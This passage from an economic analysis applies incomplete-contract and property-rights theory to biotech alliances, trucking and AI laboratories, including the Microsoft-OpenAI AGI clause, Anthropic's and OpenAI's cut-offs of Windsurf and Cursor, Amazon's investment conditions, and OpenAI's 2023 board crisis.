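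If research firms' lack of money puts control in the wrong hands, alliances signed when money is scarce should do worse. Lerner and Tsai (2000) tested this on 200 agreements from the same years in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, which Lerner, Scott Shane and Alexander Tsai published in 2003. Agreements that gave most of the control to the large partner were significantly less successful than other alliances if they were signed when research firms could raise little money from the stock market. The parties were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market recovered. The theory may not be needed to explain the poor results, since weak firms could be the ones that accept bad terms in bad years. That explains the renegotiation less well, because a rise in share prices does not make a weak project more worth controlling.

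### When nobody can specify the research

Control rights also depend on how much the parties can write into a contract. Lerner and Malmendier (2005), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, the working version of an article published in 2010, studied 584 biotechnology agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. In 37.5 per cent of them, the parties could not name a specific product to work on. Executives told Lerner and Malmendier that drug companies worried most about researchers spending the alliance's money on other projects. Ciba-Geigy had this trouble with ALZA. Although Ciba-Geigy had board seats and votes, ALZA's scientists went around the review panels, and Ciba-Geigy suspected them of publishing results that it wanted to keep for the alliance. The two companies ended the arrangement in 1981.

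Lerner and Malmendier argue that a right to end the agreement and keep the research can solve this problem. In an example with invented numbers, if the researchers stick to the project, the drug will be worth 100, and they will also make side discoveries worth 10, which their firm keeps. If they drift into other work, the drug will be worth 40 and the side discoveries 40. The drug company can see the drift but cannot prove it in court. Researchers paid a fixed fee will drift, because their firm gains 30 in side discoveries.

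Now suppose the drug company may leave and take all the research with it. If it finished alone, it would get only half the value of the drug and a fifth of the value of the side discoveries. If the researchers had drifted, leaving would bring it 20 plus 8, or 28, and staying would bring it 40 minus the payment it had promised for continuing. If they had worked honestly, leaving would bring it 52 and staying would bring it 100 minus that payment. If the payment is between 12 and 48, the company will leave only when the researchers have drifted. They would then lose everything, so they stick to the project. The arrangement costs the drug company at least 12, which it would save if a court could check what the researchers did. It cannot fine them instead, because their firm has no money.

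This reasoning implies that such clauses should appear mainly where the research is hard to specify and the research firm is poor. Lerner and Malmendier found both patterns. Around 39 per cent of the agreements let the financing company leave without a specific trigger, and 11 per cent also gave it broad rights to the research if it left. They scored each contract from zero to three by the number of such rights it granted. The average was 0.15, and contracts with no specified product scored about 0.11 higher, other things being equal. The difference persisted when they compared agreements signed by the same drug company, so it does not come from some companies always insisting on harsh terms. Among research firms with above-median finances, the difference was about half as large and not statistically significant.

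One alternative explanation is that a company wants the right to end the agreement because it is unsure whether the project or the research team is any good. Lerner and Malmendier reply that such a company would have no particular reason to demand rights to the research as well, and they find a link only when the two rights come together.

### Trucks and on-board computers

In all these studies, the firms' finances, the projects and the contracts vary together, so it is hard to isolate how the limits of contracts affect ownership. American trucking came closer to a natural experiment, because a new device suddenly made it possible to check something that contracts had left open.

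Some truck drivers own their trucks, and others drive trucks that belong to the carrier, the company that arranges the haul. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, describe a trade-off between the two. A driver who owns the truck takes care of it, while a company driver may speed to gain time for a long break, which wears out the carrier's engine. But a driver-owner can also refuse the return load that the carrier's dispatcher has found, and the dispatcher must bargain with him because he can drive away in his own truck. By industry custom, the truck's owner has the final say on its use, which is a residual control right in almost exactly Grossman and Hart's sense.

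In the late 1980s carriers began installing on-board computers that recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. The simplest cost about 500 dollars. Carriers could now check how their employees drove, which weakened the main reason for letting drivers own trucks, but the problem of refused loads remained. Baker and Hubbard used the US Census Bureau's truck surveys of 1987 and 1992 to see whether ownership shifted.

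Drivers owned more of the trucks on long hauls, where they have the most scope to speed and then rest. They also owned more of the trucks that pull specialised trailers, such as those for logs, which rarely have a return load to bargain over. Driver ownership fell where carriers adopted the computers, and it fell most on long hauls. Trucks with computers had better fuel economy, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for driver-owners, as one would expect if the computers changed how employees drove. Carriers chose which trucks to equip, so part of the fall in driver ownership could reflect carriers fitting computers to trucks they already planned to own.

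Better information does not always favour larger firms. Baker and Hubbard's companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, examined whether companies shipping goods used their own trucks or hired a carrier. The monitoring features of on-board computers pushed hauls towards the companies' own fleets, while features that helped dispatchers use trucks efficiently pushed hauls towards outside carriers.

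### Williamson's account and Whinston's objection

The main rival to property-rights theory is Oliver Williamson's older transaction-cost economics, in which a merger spares partners who depend on each other from haggling and opportunism. Economists have tested it far more often than property-rights theory. They usually study a single industry, such as power stations and coal or aluminium refineries and bauxite mines, and ask whether firms merge more often when their investments are more specific to each other. Many studies support this prediction.

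Michael Whinston pointed out in 2001 that such a finding is little evidence for or against property-rights theory, which makes no general prediction about specificity and mergers. In the worked model, if the laboratory and the cloud company can each find other partners and then lose them, separate ownership goes from slightly better than ownership by the laboratory to worse by 3, so greater specificity favours a merger. If instead they come to depend on each other's staff so completely that neither could earn anything from the assets alone, specificity also increases, but the total is 15 whoever owns the assets, so a merger achieves nothing. A researcher who measures only how much the two depend on each other cannot distinguish these cases.

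In Williamson's account, a merger should encourage investment on both sides, whereas in property-rights theory it encourages the buyer's investment and discourages the seller's. Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues (2010) used this difference to test the theories in *Vertical Integration and Technology*, with data on all British manufacturing plants from 1996 to 2001. For each firm and each input it needed, they checked whether the firm owned a plant that made the input. They measured the importance of investment in the producing and supplying industries by each industry's research spending as a share of value added.

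Firms were more likely to own a supplier when the producing industry spent heavily on research, and less likely when the supplying industry did. Both effects were larger when the input made up a large share of the producer's costs. Property-rights theory predicts this pattern, since buying a research-intensive supplier weakens the supplier's reasons to invest. The pattern would be hard to explain if mergers helped both firms to invest.

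Acemoglu and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Ownership can affect research spending as well as the reverse. To reduce this problem, they used research spending in the same industries in the United States in place of the British figures, and the results were similar or stronger. But when they compared only different inputs within the same firm, the producer's research spending was no longer statistically significant on its own. They could not see who held the residual control rights inside each firm, and they conclude by discussing how other theories could explain the results.

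The trucking evidence is less decisive on this question because Baker and Hubbard do not separate two costs of driver ownership. A dispatcher may put less effort into finding return loads because the driver might refuse them, which is under-investment as in Hart and Moore's model. The dispatcher and driver may also waste time arguing over a load that both know about, as Williamson describes.

### Experiments and contracts as reference points

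In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign ownership herself, so firms' reasons for choosing it don't complicate the results. Joep Sonnemans, Hessel Oosterbeek and Randolph Sloof published an experiment on ownership and relationship-specific investment in 2001. Such experiments suit the dispute over outside options that Moore worries about, because the experimenter decides when people can use theirs. Experiments on hold-up also commonly find that people invest more than self-interest alone would justify, because partners often share the gains more fairly than they have to. If that is also true of companies, the model overstates how much hold-up discourages investment.

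Hart and Moore themselves dropped the assumption of frictionless renegotiation in 2008. In their new version of the theory, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. Each compares what it gets with the best outcome the contract allowed. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and retaliates by doing only what the contract requires and withholding cooperation that no court could enforce.

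Suppose a contract lets the price of a service fall anywhere between 10 and 20, and the parties settle on 14. The seller feels 6 worse off than she could have been, and the buyer 4. If each harms the other by half the size of their own grievance, the total loss is 5. The loss is the same at any price in the range, because the two grievances always add up to 10. A fixed price of 14 would cause no grievance, but the seller would refuse to supply if her cost unexpectedly rose to 16. The parties therefore have to weigh flexibility against resentment. The earlier theory gave them no reason to prefer a fixed price.

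Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in an experiment published in 2011. Buyers could offer either a fixed price or a price range to sellers whose costs were uncertain, and competition among sellers set the terms. Under a range, the buyer chose the final price once the cost was known. The seller then chose between normal and low quality. Low quality hurt the buyer and cost the seller slightly more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Sellers chose it anyway, much more often under price ranges than under fixed prices, and buyers often chose fixed prices even though this ruled out some profitable trades.

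The experiment supports the idea that contracts create expectations, but it does not test who should own an asset. It is also unclear how closely the participants' resentment resembles that of companies, whose managers answer to boards and shareholders. But the researchers in a partnership are individuals too, and they can easily do less than their best without breaking any contract.

### From drug companies to AI laboratories

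The biotechnology evidence suggests that an AI laboratory's early agreements will reflect how badly it needed money when it signed them, and that a laboratory with several possible funders will give up less. The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett finds that laboratories often have such alternatives. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), he describes a division of labour in which large technology companies supply money and computing power and developers supply expertise, usually without exclusivity. This would put many laboratories closer to ImmuLogic's position than to ALZA's. Most AI research also resembles the biotechnology projects with no named product, so funders would probably ask for the right to leave and take something with them.

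Lerner and Merges's numbers do not transfer to large AI laboratories. Repligen, which was richer than most firms in their sample, had total assets of 41 million dollars. Extending their regression to a firm with about 850 million dollars of equity gives a prediction of zero rights for the financing company. Large AI laboratories have raised billions, yet their funders still hold important rights.

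Biotechnology is also slow. The agreements Lerner and Malmendier studied lasted about four years on average. They report that only 14 per cent of the alliances followed by Lerner, Shane and Tsai had led to an approved product by the end of 1998. ALZA and Ciba-Geigy had almost four years to discover that their arrangement did not work, and the partners Lerner and Tsai studied could wait for the stock market to recover before renegotiating. Partners in an AI takeoff might have only weeks to discover such problems and renegotiate.

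The largest difference between these cases and AI laboratories is that weights can be copied. A truck can carry only one load at a time, and in Lerner and Malmendier's model a drug company loses a lot by finishing a project without the researchers who began it. A cloud company with its own chips and a copy of a laboratory's weights might lose much less. In the invented example, suppose the drug company could realise the drug's full value alone. Even after honest work, it would get 102 by leaving and at most 100 by staying, so it would always leave. With an exit fee of 5 and no payment for staying, it would stay after honest work, when leaving would bring only 97, and leave after a drift, when leaving would bring 43 and staying 40. But if a takeoff multiplied every value by ten, leaving after honest work would bring 20 more than staying before the fee, and a fee of 5 would no longer stop the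 company. The parties could tie the fee to the model's value, but they would need a measure of that value that a court could check.

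## Microsoft and OpenAI: the clause on artificial general intelligence, 2019–2026

When Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019, their contract included a clause that made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025 and dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI never publicly invoked it, but for almost seven years it affected what each side could demand from the other.

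### A licence that excluded AGI

Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later explained on its web page *Our structure* that the board of its controlling non-profit would decide when it had reached AGI, and that an AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology until the contract expired, which Microsoft said in January 2025 would be in 2030.

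It was therefore up to OpenAI to decide a question on which its interests conflicted with Microsoft's. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. Windows Central relayed claims that OpenAI had considered doing so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The Information had reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars. That test relied on a forecast of what a system could earn, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether it had been met.

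The power to declare AGI could be worth a lot even if OpenAI never used it. In the worked model's takeoff, a laboratory without replacement chips gets only 15 of the 100 if the cloud company can make 70 alone with a licensed copy. If the laboratory could cancel the licence by declaring AGI, the cloud company's outside option would fall to 5 and the laboratory would get 47.5. If a court would uphold the declaration only half the time, the cloud company's outside option would be worth 37.5 on average and the laboratory would get 31.25, about twice its share without the power to declare AGI.

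This calculation assumes that the cloud company stops using the model when it loses the right to do so. The companies' October 2025 terms make clear that Microsoft's licence covered the weights themselves. If OpenAI had delivered a system's weights and then declared the system to be AGI, Microsoft would have kept the weights and the chips to run them, and lost only the right to do so. OpenAI could have avoided the risk of unauthorised use by declaring AGI before delivering the weights.

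### Why a contract might move control from one party to another

Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) explains why parties would want rights to depend on how a project turns out. In their model, the investor cares only about money, while the founder also values running the project for its own sake and has no money of her own.

Suppose the founder needs 80, and the investor will receive all the money the project earns. The project is equally likely to go well or badly. Once they know which, somebody must decide whether to continue or sell it.

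| | Money if they continue | Founder's own benefit if they continue | Money if they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project goes well | 100 | 40 | 110 |
| Project goes badly | 20 | 30 | 70 |

If the project goes well, continuing creates 140 of value and selling creates 110. If it goes badly, continuing creates 50 and selling creates 70. An investor with control would sell in both cases. The founder would pay him 10 to keep a successful project going, but she doesn't have 10, so he sells and they lose 30 of value.

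If the founder has control, she continues unless the investor pays her to stop. When the project goes badly, a sale adds 20 in total, which the two split equally, so the founder gets 40 and the investor 30. The investor then expects 65 on average, less than the 80 he would put in, and refuses to invest. But if he gets control only when the project goes badly, which economists call contingent control, they make the better decision in both cases and he expects 85.

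The contract must name a measure that a court can check and that shows how the project is going. If the measure is wrong one time in five, whether the project goes well or badly, the investor expects 82 and still invests. He refuses if it is wrong more than one time in three, because he then expects less than 80.

The 2019 clause had a similar structure. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so no payment could make up for losing control of AGI. That control mattered most if the research succeeded completely. Microsoft had broad rights while the research fell short of AGI, but if it reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its claim to the systems OpenAI cared about most. The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it AGI.

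But AGI is a much worse trigger than the earnings or net worth in venture capital contracts. To apply OpenAI's definition, somebody would have to decide which work counts as economically valuable, whether to compare the system with an average worker or an expert, and whether it is autonomous enough if people still check its output. OpenAI would have the best evidence. Capabilities also improve by degrees, whereas the clause would have taken effect all at once, so a small difference of opinion about a system could have moved a very large sum from one company to the other, giving both a reason to fight over it.

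### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, alongside a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about 135 billion dollars (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration.

The new terms also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had been reached. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". But a verified declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the requirement that OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft told investors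 the next day that these rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030". In the worked model, the laboratory could no longer raise its share from 15 to 47.5 by declaring AGI, because the cloud company would keep its licensed copy either way.

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research would still end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models. The definition excluded weights and model architecture but included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. If AI began to speed up its own development rapidly, a laboratory might keep its best model for AI research in-house for months. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to such a model, although Microsoft would still have had the weights of every model OpenAI sold.

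OpenAI also controlled when the panel would meet, since the experts would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. They could reject a premature claim, but Microsoft had no stated right to ask them whether OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. OpenAI might have had a reason to delay, because until it declared AGI, the agreement limited the computing power of any model that Microsoft developed towards AGI with OpenAI's technology, though Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. According to OpenAI, the limits were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. A delay would have kept those limits in place, but OpenAI would also have had to keep paying a share of its revenue.

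### Contracts about payoffs instead of events

The panel had to interpret the term AGI because the companies had made their rights depend on it. By the argument of Maskin and Tirole's *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), the companies might not have needed the term. The coal mine's system of announcements, challenges and fines dealt with facts that a court cannot check, and the paper applied similar devices to events that nobody can describe in advance. Maskin and Tirole pointed out that the theory of incomplete contracts assumes that people foresee roughly what they stand to gain or lose, and that people who can foresee these payoffs can write a contract about them. Without that foresight, they could not decide how much to invest.

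Suppose that in 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI cannot describe a future system but know it will be worth either 30 or 1,000 to Microsoft. They agree that Microsoft may use the system in either case and will pay 10 if it is worth 30 and 400 if it is worth 1,000. Once the system exists, they can easily describe it, and Microsoft states what it is worth. If Microsoft says 30, OpenAI can challenge this under the same rules as in the coal mine example, with an offer at 500 that Microsoft would accept only if it had lied. The contract then works as well as one that described the system from the start.

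Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. When Microsoft and OpenAI give different values, an outsider knows that at least one is lying but not which. A contract could deter lying by fining both companies, but they would then prefer to cancel it and keep the money. If one company instead pays the other, the contract may reward the liar.

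In Hart and Moore's model, a buyer and a seller will want to trade one of many possible goods but do not yet know which. If they cannot rule out renegotiation, the best contract becomes hardly better than no contract as the number of possible goods grows.

In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden and two co-authors found another weakness. A small amount of doubt about the value is enough to remove the incentive to tell the truth. The device assumes that both sides know the value and know that the other knows it. Suppose instead that each has very good but slightly imperfect information, and that Microsoft says the system is worth 30 while OpenAI's evidence suggests 1,000. If Microsoft is usually honest, OpenAI will conclude that Microsoft probably made a mistake and believes the lower figure. Microsoft would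 then refuse to buy at 500, and OpenAI would have to pay the fine for a failed challenge, so OpenAI does not challenge. Microsoft can predict this and safely give the lower figure even when it knows that the system is worth 1,000.

The expert panel was a simpler arrangement than Maskin and Tirole's. A court would only have had to check whether the panel had verified the declaration, not whether the system was AGI. The panel also took the final decision away from the company with the most to gain. But it was supposed to judge an event, not a payoff, so it still had to settle what AGI meant. The companies' announcement did not include a definition, a deadline or a way of choosing the experts.

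The panel would also have faced the doubt that Aghion and his co-authors describe. Even the people who train a new system are unsure of its abilities, and the experts would have depended on OpenAI's tests and records. With months to work and stable technology, they could probably have rejected an obviously premature claim of AGI. In a takeoff, they would have had less time, their answer would have mattered more to both sides, and OpenAI might have trained a better system before they finished assessing the first. The October agreement reduced this danger more by extending the licence to 2032 than by creating the panel.

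### April 2026: dates and a cap

Six months later the companies removed the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relays reporting by The Information, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft was concerned might breach the existing contract. The October agreement had kept API products on Azure and allowed OpenAI to offer other products on any cloud, so a dispute would probably have been about which category a new product belonged to. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks.

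OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 27 April, and Microsoft published the same terms. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although Microsoft remains its main one. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

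| Period | What AGI would end | Who decided | Microsoft's licence to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | Microsoft's right to use the AGI system | OpenAI's board | Covered only systems before AGI |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research | An expert panel, after OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

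The cap is close to what Maskin and Tirole had in mind. If a takeoff multiplied OpenAI's revenue, its payments would stop at an agreed sum, which an auditor can check, and nobody would have to decide whether a takeoff had happened. But the cap covers only OpenAI's sales. A model that OpenAI used solely for its own research would earn nothing directly, so neither the revenue share nor the cap would reflect its value.

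The licence is harder to value in money because much of its worth to Microsoft depends on what Microsoft does with the models. On a call with investors two days later, Nadella said Microsoft had a frontier model, "royalty free", with full rights until 2032, and planned to exploit it fully (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI gained the right to license its technology to others and, as PPC Land explains, can now grant similar rights to another cloud provider without breaching its agreement with Microsoft.

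Both companies can now use the same weights, which changes the bargain in the worked model. Suppose the laboratory could earn 40 with another provider's chips, and this competition cut what the cloud company could earn from its own copy from 70 to 45. The laboratory would then get 47.5 instead of 15, and the two companies together would lose only 15 instead of 30 if they failed to agree.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities." Read literally, this releases OpenAI from the commitment only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to provide that support. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) paraphrases the condition as "cannot or chooses not to", which is probably what the companies meant. The full contract may be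 clearer. If it isn't, a dispute over whether Microsoft could supply enough chips for a new product would depend on whether the condition means "and" or "or".

The companies also did not say what happened to Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. The October agreement treated research separately from models and products, and OpenAI's April announcement mentions only a licence for models and products. Microsoft may have given up access to the research, or it may keep access until 2030 without the AGI condition. Losing access could matter in a takeoff, because the October definition counted internal models as research. If Microsoft has lost access and the new licence uses the same definition, OpenAI could withhold its strongest model by keeping it for internal use.

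Press accounts also differ on what happens after 2032. The companies have published an end date but no terms for what follows, and Nadella told investors only that Microsoft would have its rights "all the way to '32". On that evidence, Microsoft has no right to models that OpenAI develops later without a new agreement. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft must then delete the weights it has or can keep using models that it built from them. OpenAI, as the owner, would decide whatever the contract leaves open, although Microsoft would still hold copies of the weights.

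Malik's article of 28 July 2026 reports that the companies had revised their partnership "again". This was almost certainly a late report of the April agreement, since Malik describes the same licence, revenue share and cap and cites no new document. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which covers Microsoft's 28 October filing, still describes the April agreement as the one that binds OpenAI.

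The same filing shows how much the companies still depend on each other. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was 10 billion dollars in the quarter to September, nearly 11 per cent of its sales. At the end of the quarter OpenAI still owed it 7.2 billion dollars from earlier dealings, which is not additional revenue. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24 per cent, which gives it a large claim on OpenAI's profits but not control over what OpenAI does with its models.

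Microsoft has alternatives, however. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), states that the company's research and product development do not depend materially on any single licence. That is a general statement about a very large company, but Microsoft also sells models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and develops its own.

### A copy of the weights and a customer account

Most companies that use a laboratory's models have no copy of them. They send requests to the laboratory's servers, which the laboratory can stop answering. Windsurf, which made a coding tool, depended on Anthropic's Claude models in this way. In June 2025, after the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, the company announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all its direct capacity with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that it would be odd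 for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Cursor, another coding tool, had a similar problem after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX also owns the AI laboratory xAI, which competes with OpenAI. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November, about eleven weeks later.

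Anthropic and OpenAI were refusing to supply a competitor, not asking for a higher price, so neither case was hold-up in the strict sense. But both laboratories used the power to exclude, which Hart and Moore treat as the essence of ownership. A customer that believed its contract forbade a cut-off would have to go to court while its product was already failing.

Microsoft's copy reverses this. If the companies disagreed about a model that OpenAI had already delivered, Microsoft could keep running it on its own chips, and OpenAI would have to ask a court to stop it. Microsoft could wait longer than OpenAI because it would already have what it needed. A large company would still hesitate to ignore a contract openly, since it depends on courts to protect its own property.

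But the copy protects Microsoft only for models it has already received. If OpenAI withheld its next model, Microsoft would have to sue, much as Windsurf would have had to. This limit matters more the faster models improve. Suppose the cloud company's copy could earn 70 while it was the best model available but only 20 once the laboratory had a much better one. If the laboratory still had no other chips, its share of the 100 would rise from 15 to 40. In a takeoff, a licence that guarantees prompt access to new models could therefore be worth much more than one that only lets a partner keep the old ones.

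Microsoft's licence also covered more than OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, and press reports attributed this partly to the Microsoft agreement. The purchase would have given Microsoft a claim to Windsurf's technology, which OpenAI and Windsurf reportedly could not persuade Microsoft to give up. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive.

### AGI or a stock market listing

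The idea of an AGI trigger returned in Amazon's investment in OpenAI. In February 2026 the two companies announced that Amazon would invest 50 billion dollars, 15 billion at first and 35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. They did not name the conditions, but according to press reports, OpenAI could meet them by listing its shares on a stock exchange or by reaching AGI.

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI can get Amazon's $35 billion either by achieving AGI, which is very hard to verify, or by listing its shares on an exchange, which is easy to verify. OpenAI therefore would not have to prove that it had achieved AGI, because it could list instead. The AGI condition would matter only if OpenAI made a great advance before it was ready to list, and Amazon would then have a strong financial reason to question the claim.

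OpenAI has not yet listed. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had filed confidential listing documents in June but had not decided when to list. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a Financial Times report that Altman thought a listing unlikely before 2027. Unless Amazon waives the reported conditions on its remaining payment, OpenAI may have to wait for that money or find it elsewhere. OpenAI had reportedly discussed raising private money at a valuation above 1.2 trillion dollars, which would make it less dependent on Amazon's payment.

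## OpenAI in 2023 and Inflection in 2024: owners whose staff could leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors legally controlled its weights but could not keep the people who knew how to improve them. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday, after almost all the staff threatened to join Microsoft. Four months later Microsoft hired nearly everyone at another laboratory, Inflection AI, whose owners kept the company and its models.

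Much of the detail about OpenAI became public only in 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a jury rejected in May (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The evidence needs some caution, because most of the witnesses were defending their own conduct. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

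### What the board controlled

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI during the crisis. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out who held which rights. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's strategy and day-to-day management through a wholly owned company. Of its six directors, Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but it could not appoint a director and had only the voting rights that usually protect investors.

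The directors therefore held the residual control rights over the weights, the training code and ChatGPT. They did not own the compute, which OpenAI rented from Microsoft, its exclusive supplier. Microsoft already had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the staff could resign.

### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon the next day, Pacific time, they dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

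Testimony in 2026 showed that the decision was not sudden, although the announcement made it look so. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, Sutskever testified that, at the board's request, he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman had lied, in a 52-page document. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that he spent months on it. Sutskever had also talked to Murati about removing Altman.

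By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could register on Monday morning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

On Sunday the directors confirmed that Altman would not return and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, with the "resources needed for their success" (Fortune, 2023). The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the merger.

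On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that the number of signatories rose from around 500 to more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the day's final count as 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, but three directors still refused the staff's demands.

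Early on Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that any OpenAI employee could have a job at Microsoft. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it, and D'Angelo would stay. The changes took effect on 29 November, but Altman did not regain a board seat until March 2024.

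Witnesses in 2026 disagreed about how hard Microsoft had pushed. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, but McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted to restore things to how they had been. Text messages show that Altman consulted Microsoft's executives on Tuesday about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported from the trial. Neither joined the new board, but the messages do not show whether they would have joined without his objection.

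The CMA concluded in 2025 that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that his executives and staff had each played an important part.

### What the directors could do without the staff

On Monday night the directors still had every legal right they had held on Friday, but all but 23 employees had signed the letter. Customers could have kept using the existing models for a while. To improve those models or stay ahead of competitors, the directors would have needed a new research team. They were probably interested in Anthropic because it had one.

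Suppose OpenAI's assets and staff together were worth 100. If one researcher resigned, the directors would still have perhaps 99, so they could refuse almost any demand she made. If 747 people left together, the directors might have 10, while the staff could produce 60 at Microsoft. Under the equal split in the worked model, the staff would get 75 and the directors 25. If the staff's only alternative were to scatter among other employers and earn 20 in total, they would get 55.

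However, the non-profit had no shareholders and its directors owed their duties to its purpose, so they were not bargaining for money. They could have accepted the company's collapse if they thought the mission required it. But after Microsoft's offer, refusing would have moved the same people and much of the same research to a company over which the non-profit had no say.

Hart and Moore's theory of indispensable people fits this outcome, except that no single employee was indispensable. The directors had found two replacements for Altman in three days, and the models would have run without him. The directors tried to use an owner's power to dismiss one person and keep the others, but the staff took that option away by threatening to leave as a group. The outcome was close to the majority vote that Hart and Moore recommend for projects that depend on a whole team, although they judge arrangements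 by the joint value of the project, which does not include a charitable mission.

### Formal authority and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) offers another explanation for weak owners. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An owner who knows little about the options will usually approve a better-informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that it is better for the owner than doing nothing.

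Suppose a board values its own preferred decision at 10 and its managers' preferred decision at 6. The board learns enough to choose for itself in 20 per cent of cases. In the rest, the managers know enough to make a proposal nine times in ten, so their choice is adopted in 72 per cent of all cases. The board gets 6.32 on average. It could study twice as many decisions, but managers who expect to be overruled have less reason to work on proposals. If they had a proposal only six times in ten, the board's average would fall to 6.16, even before counting its extra work. An owner may therefore do better by leaving much of the real authority to others.

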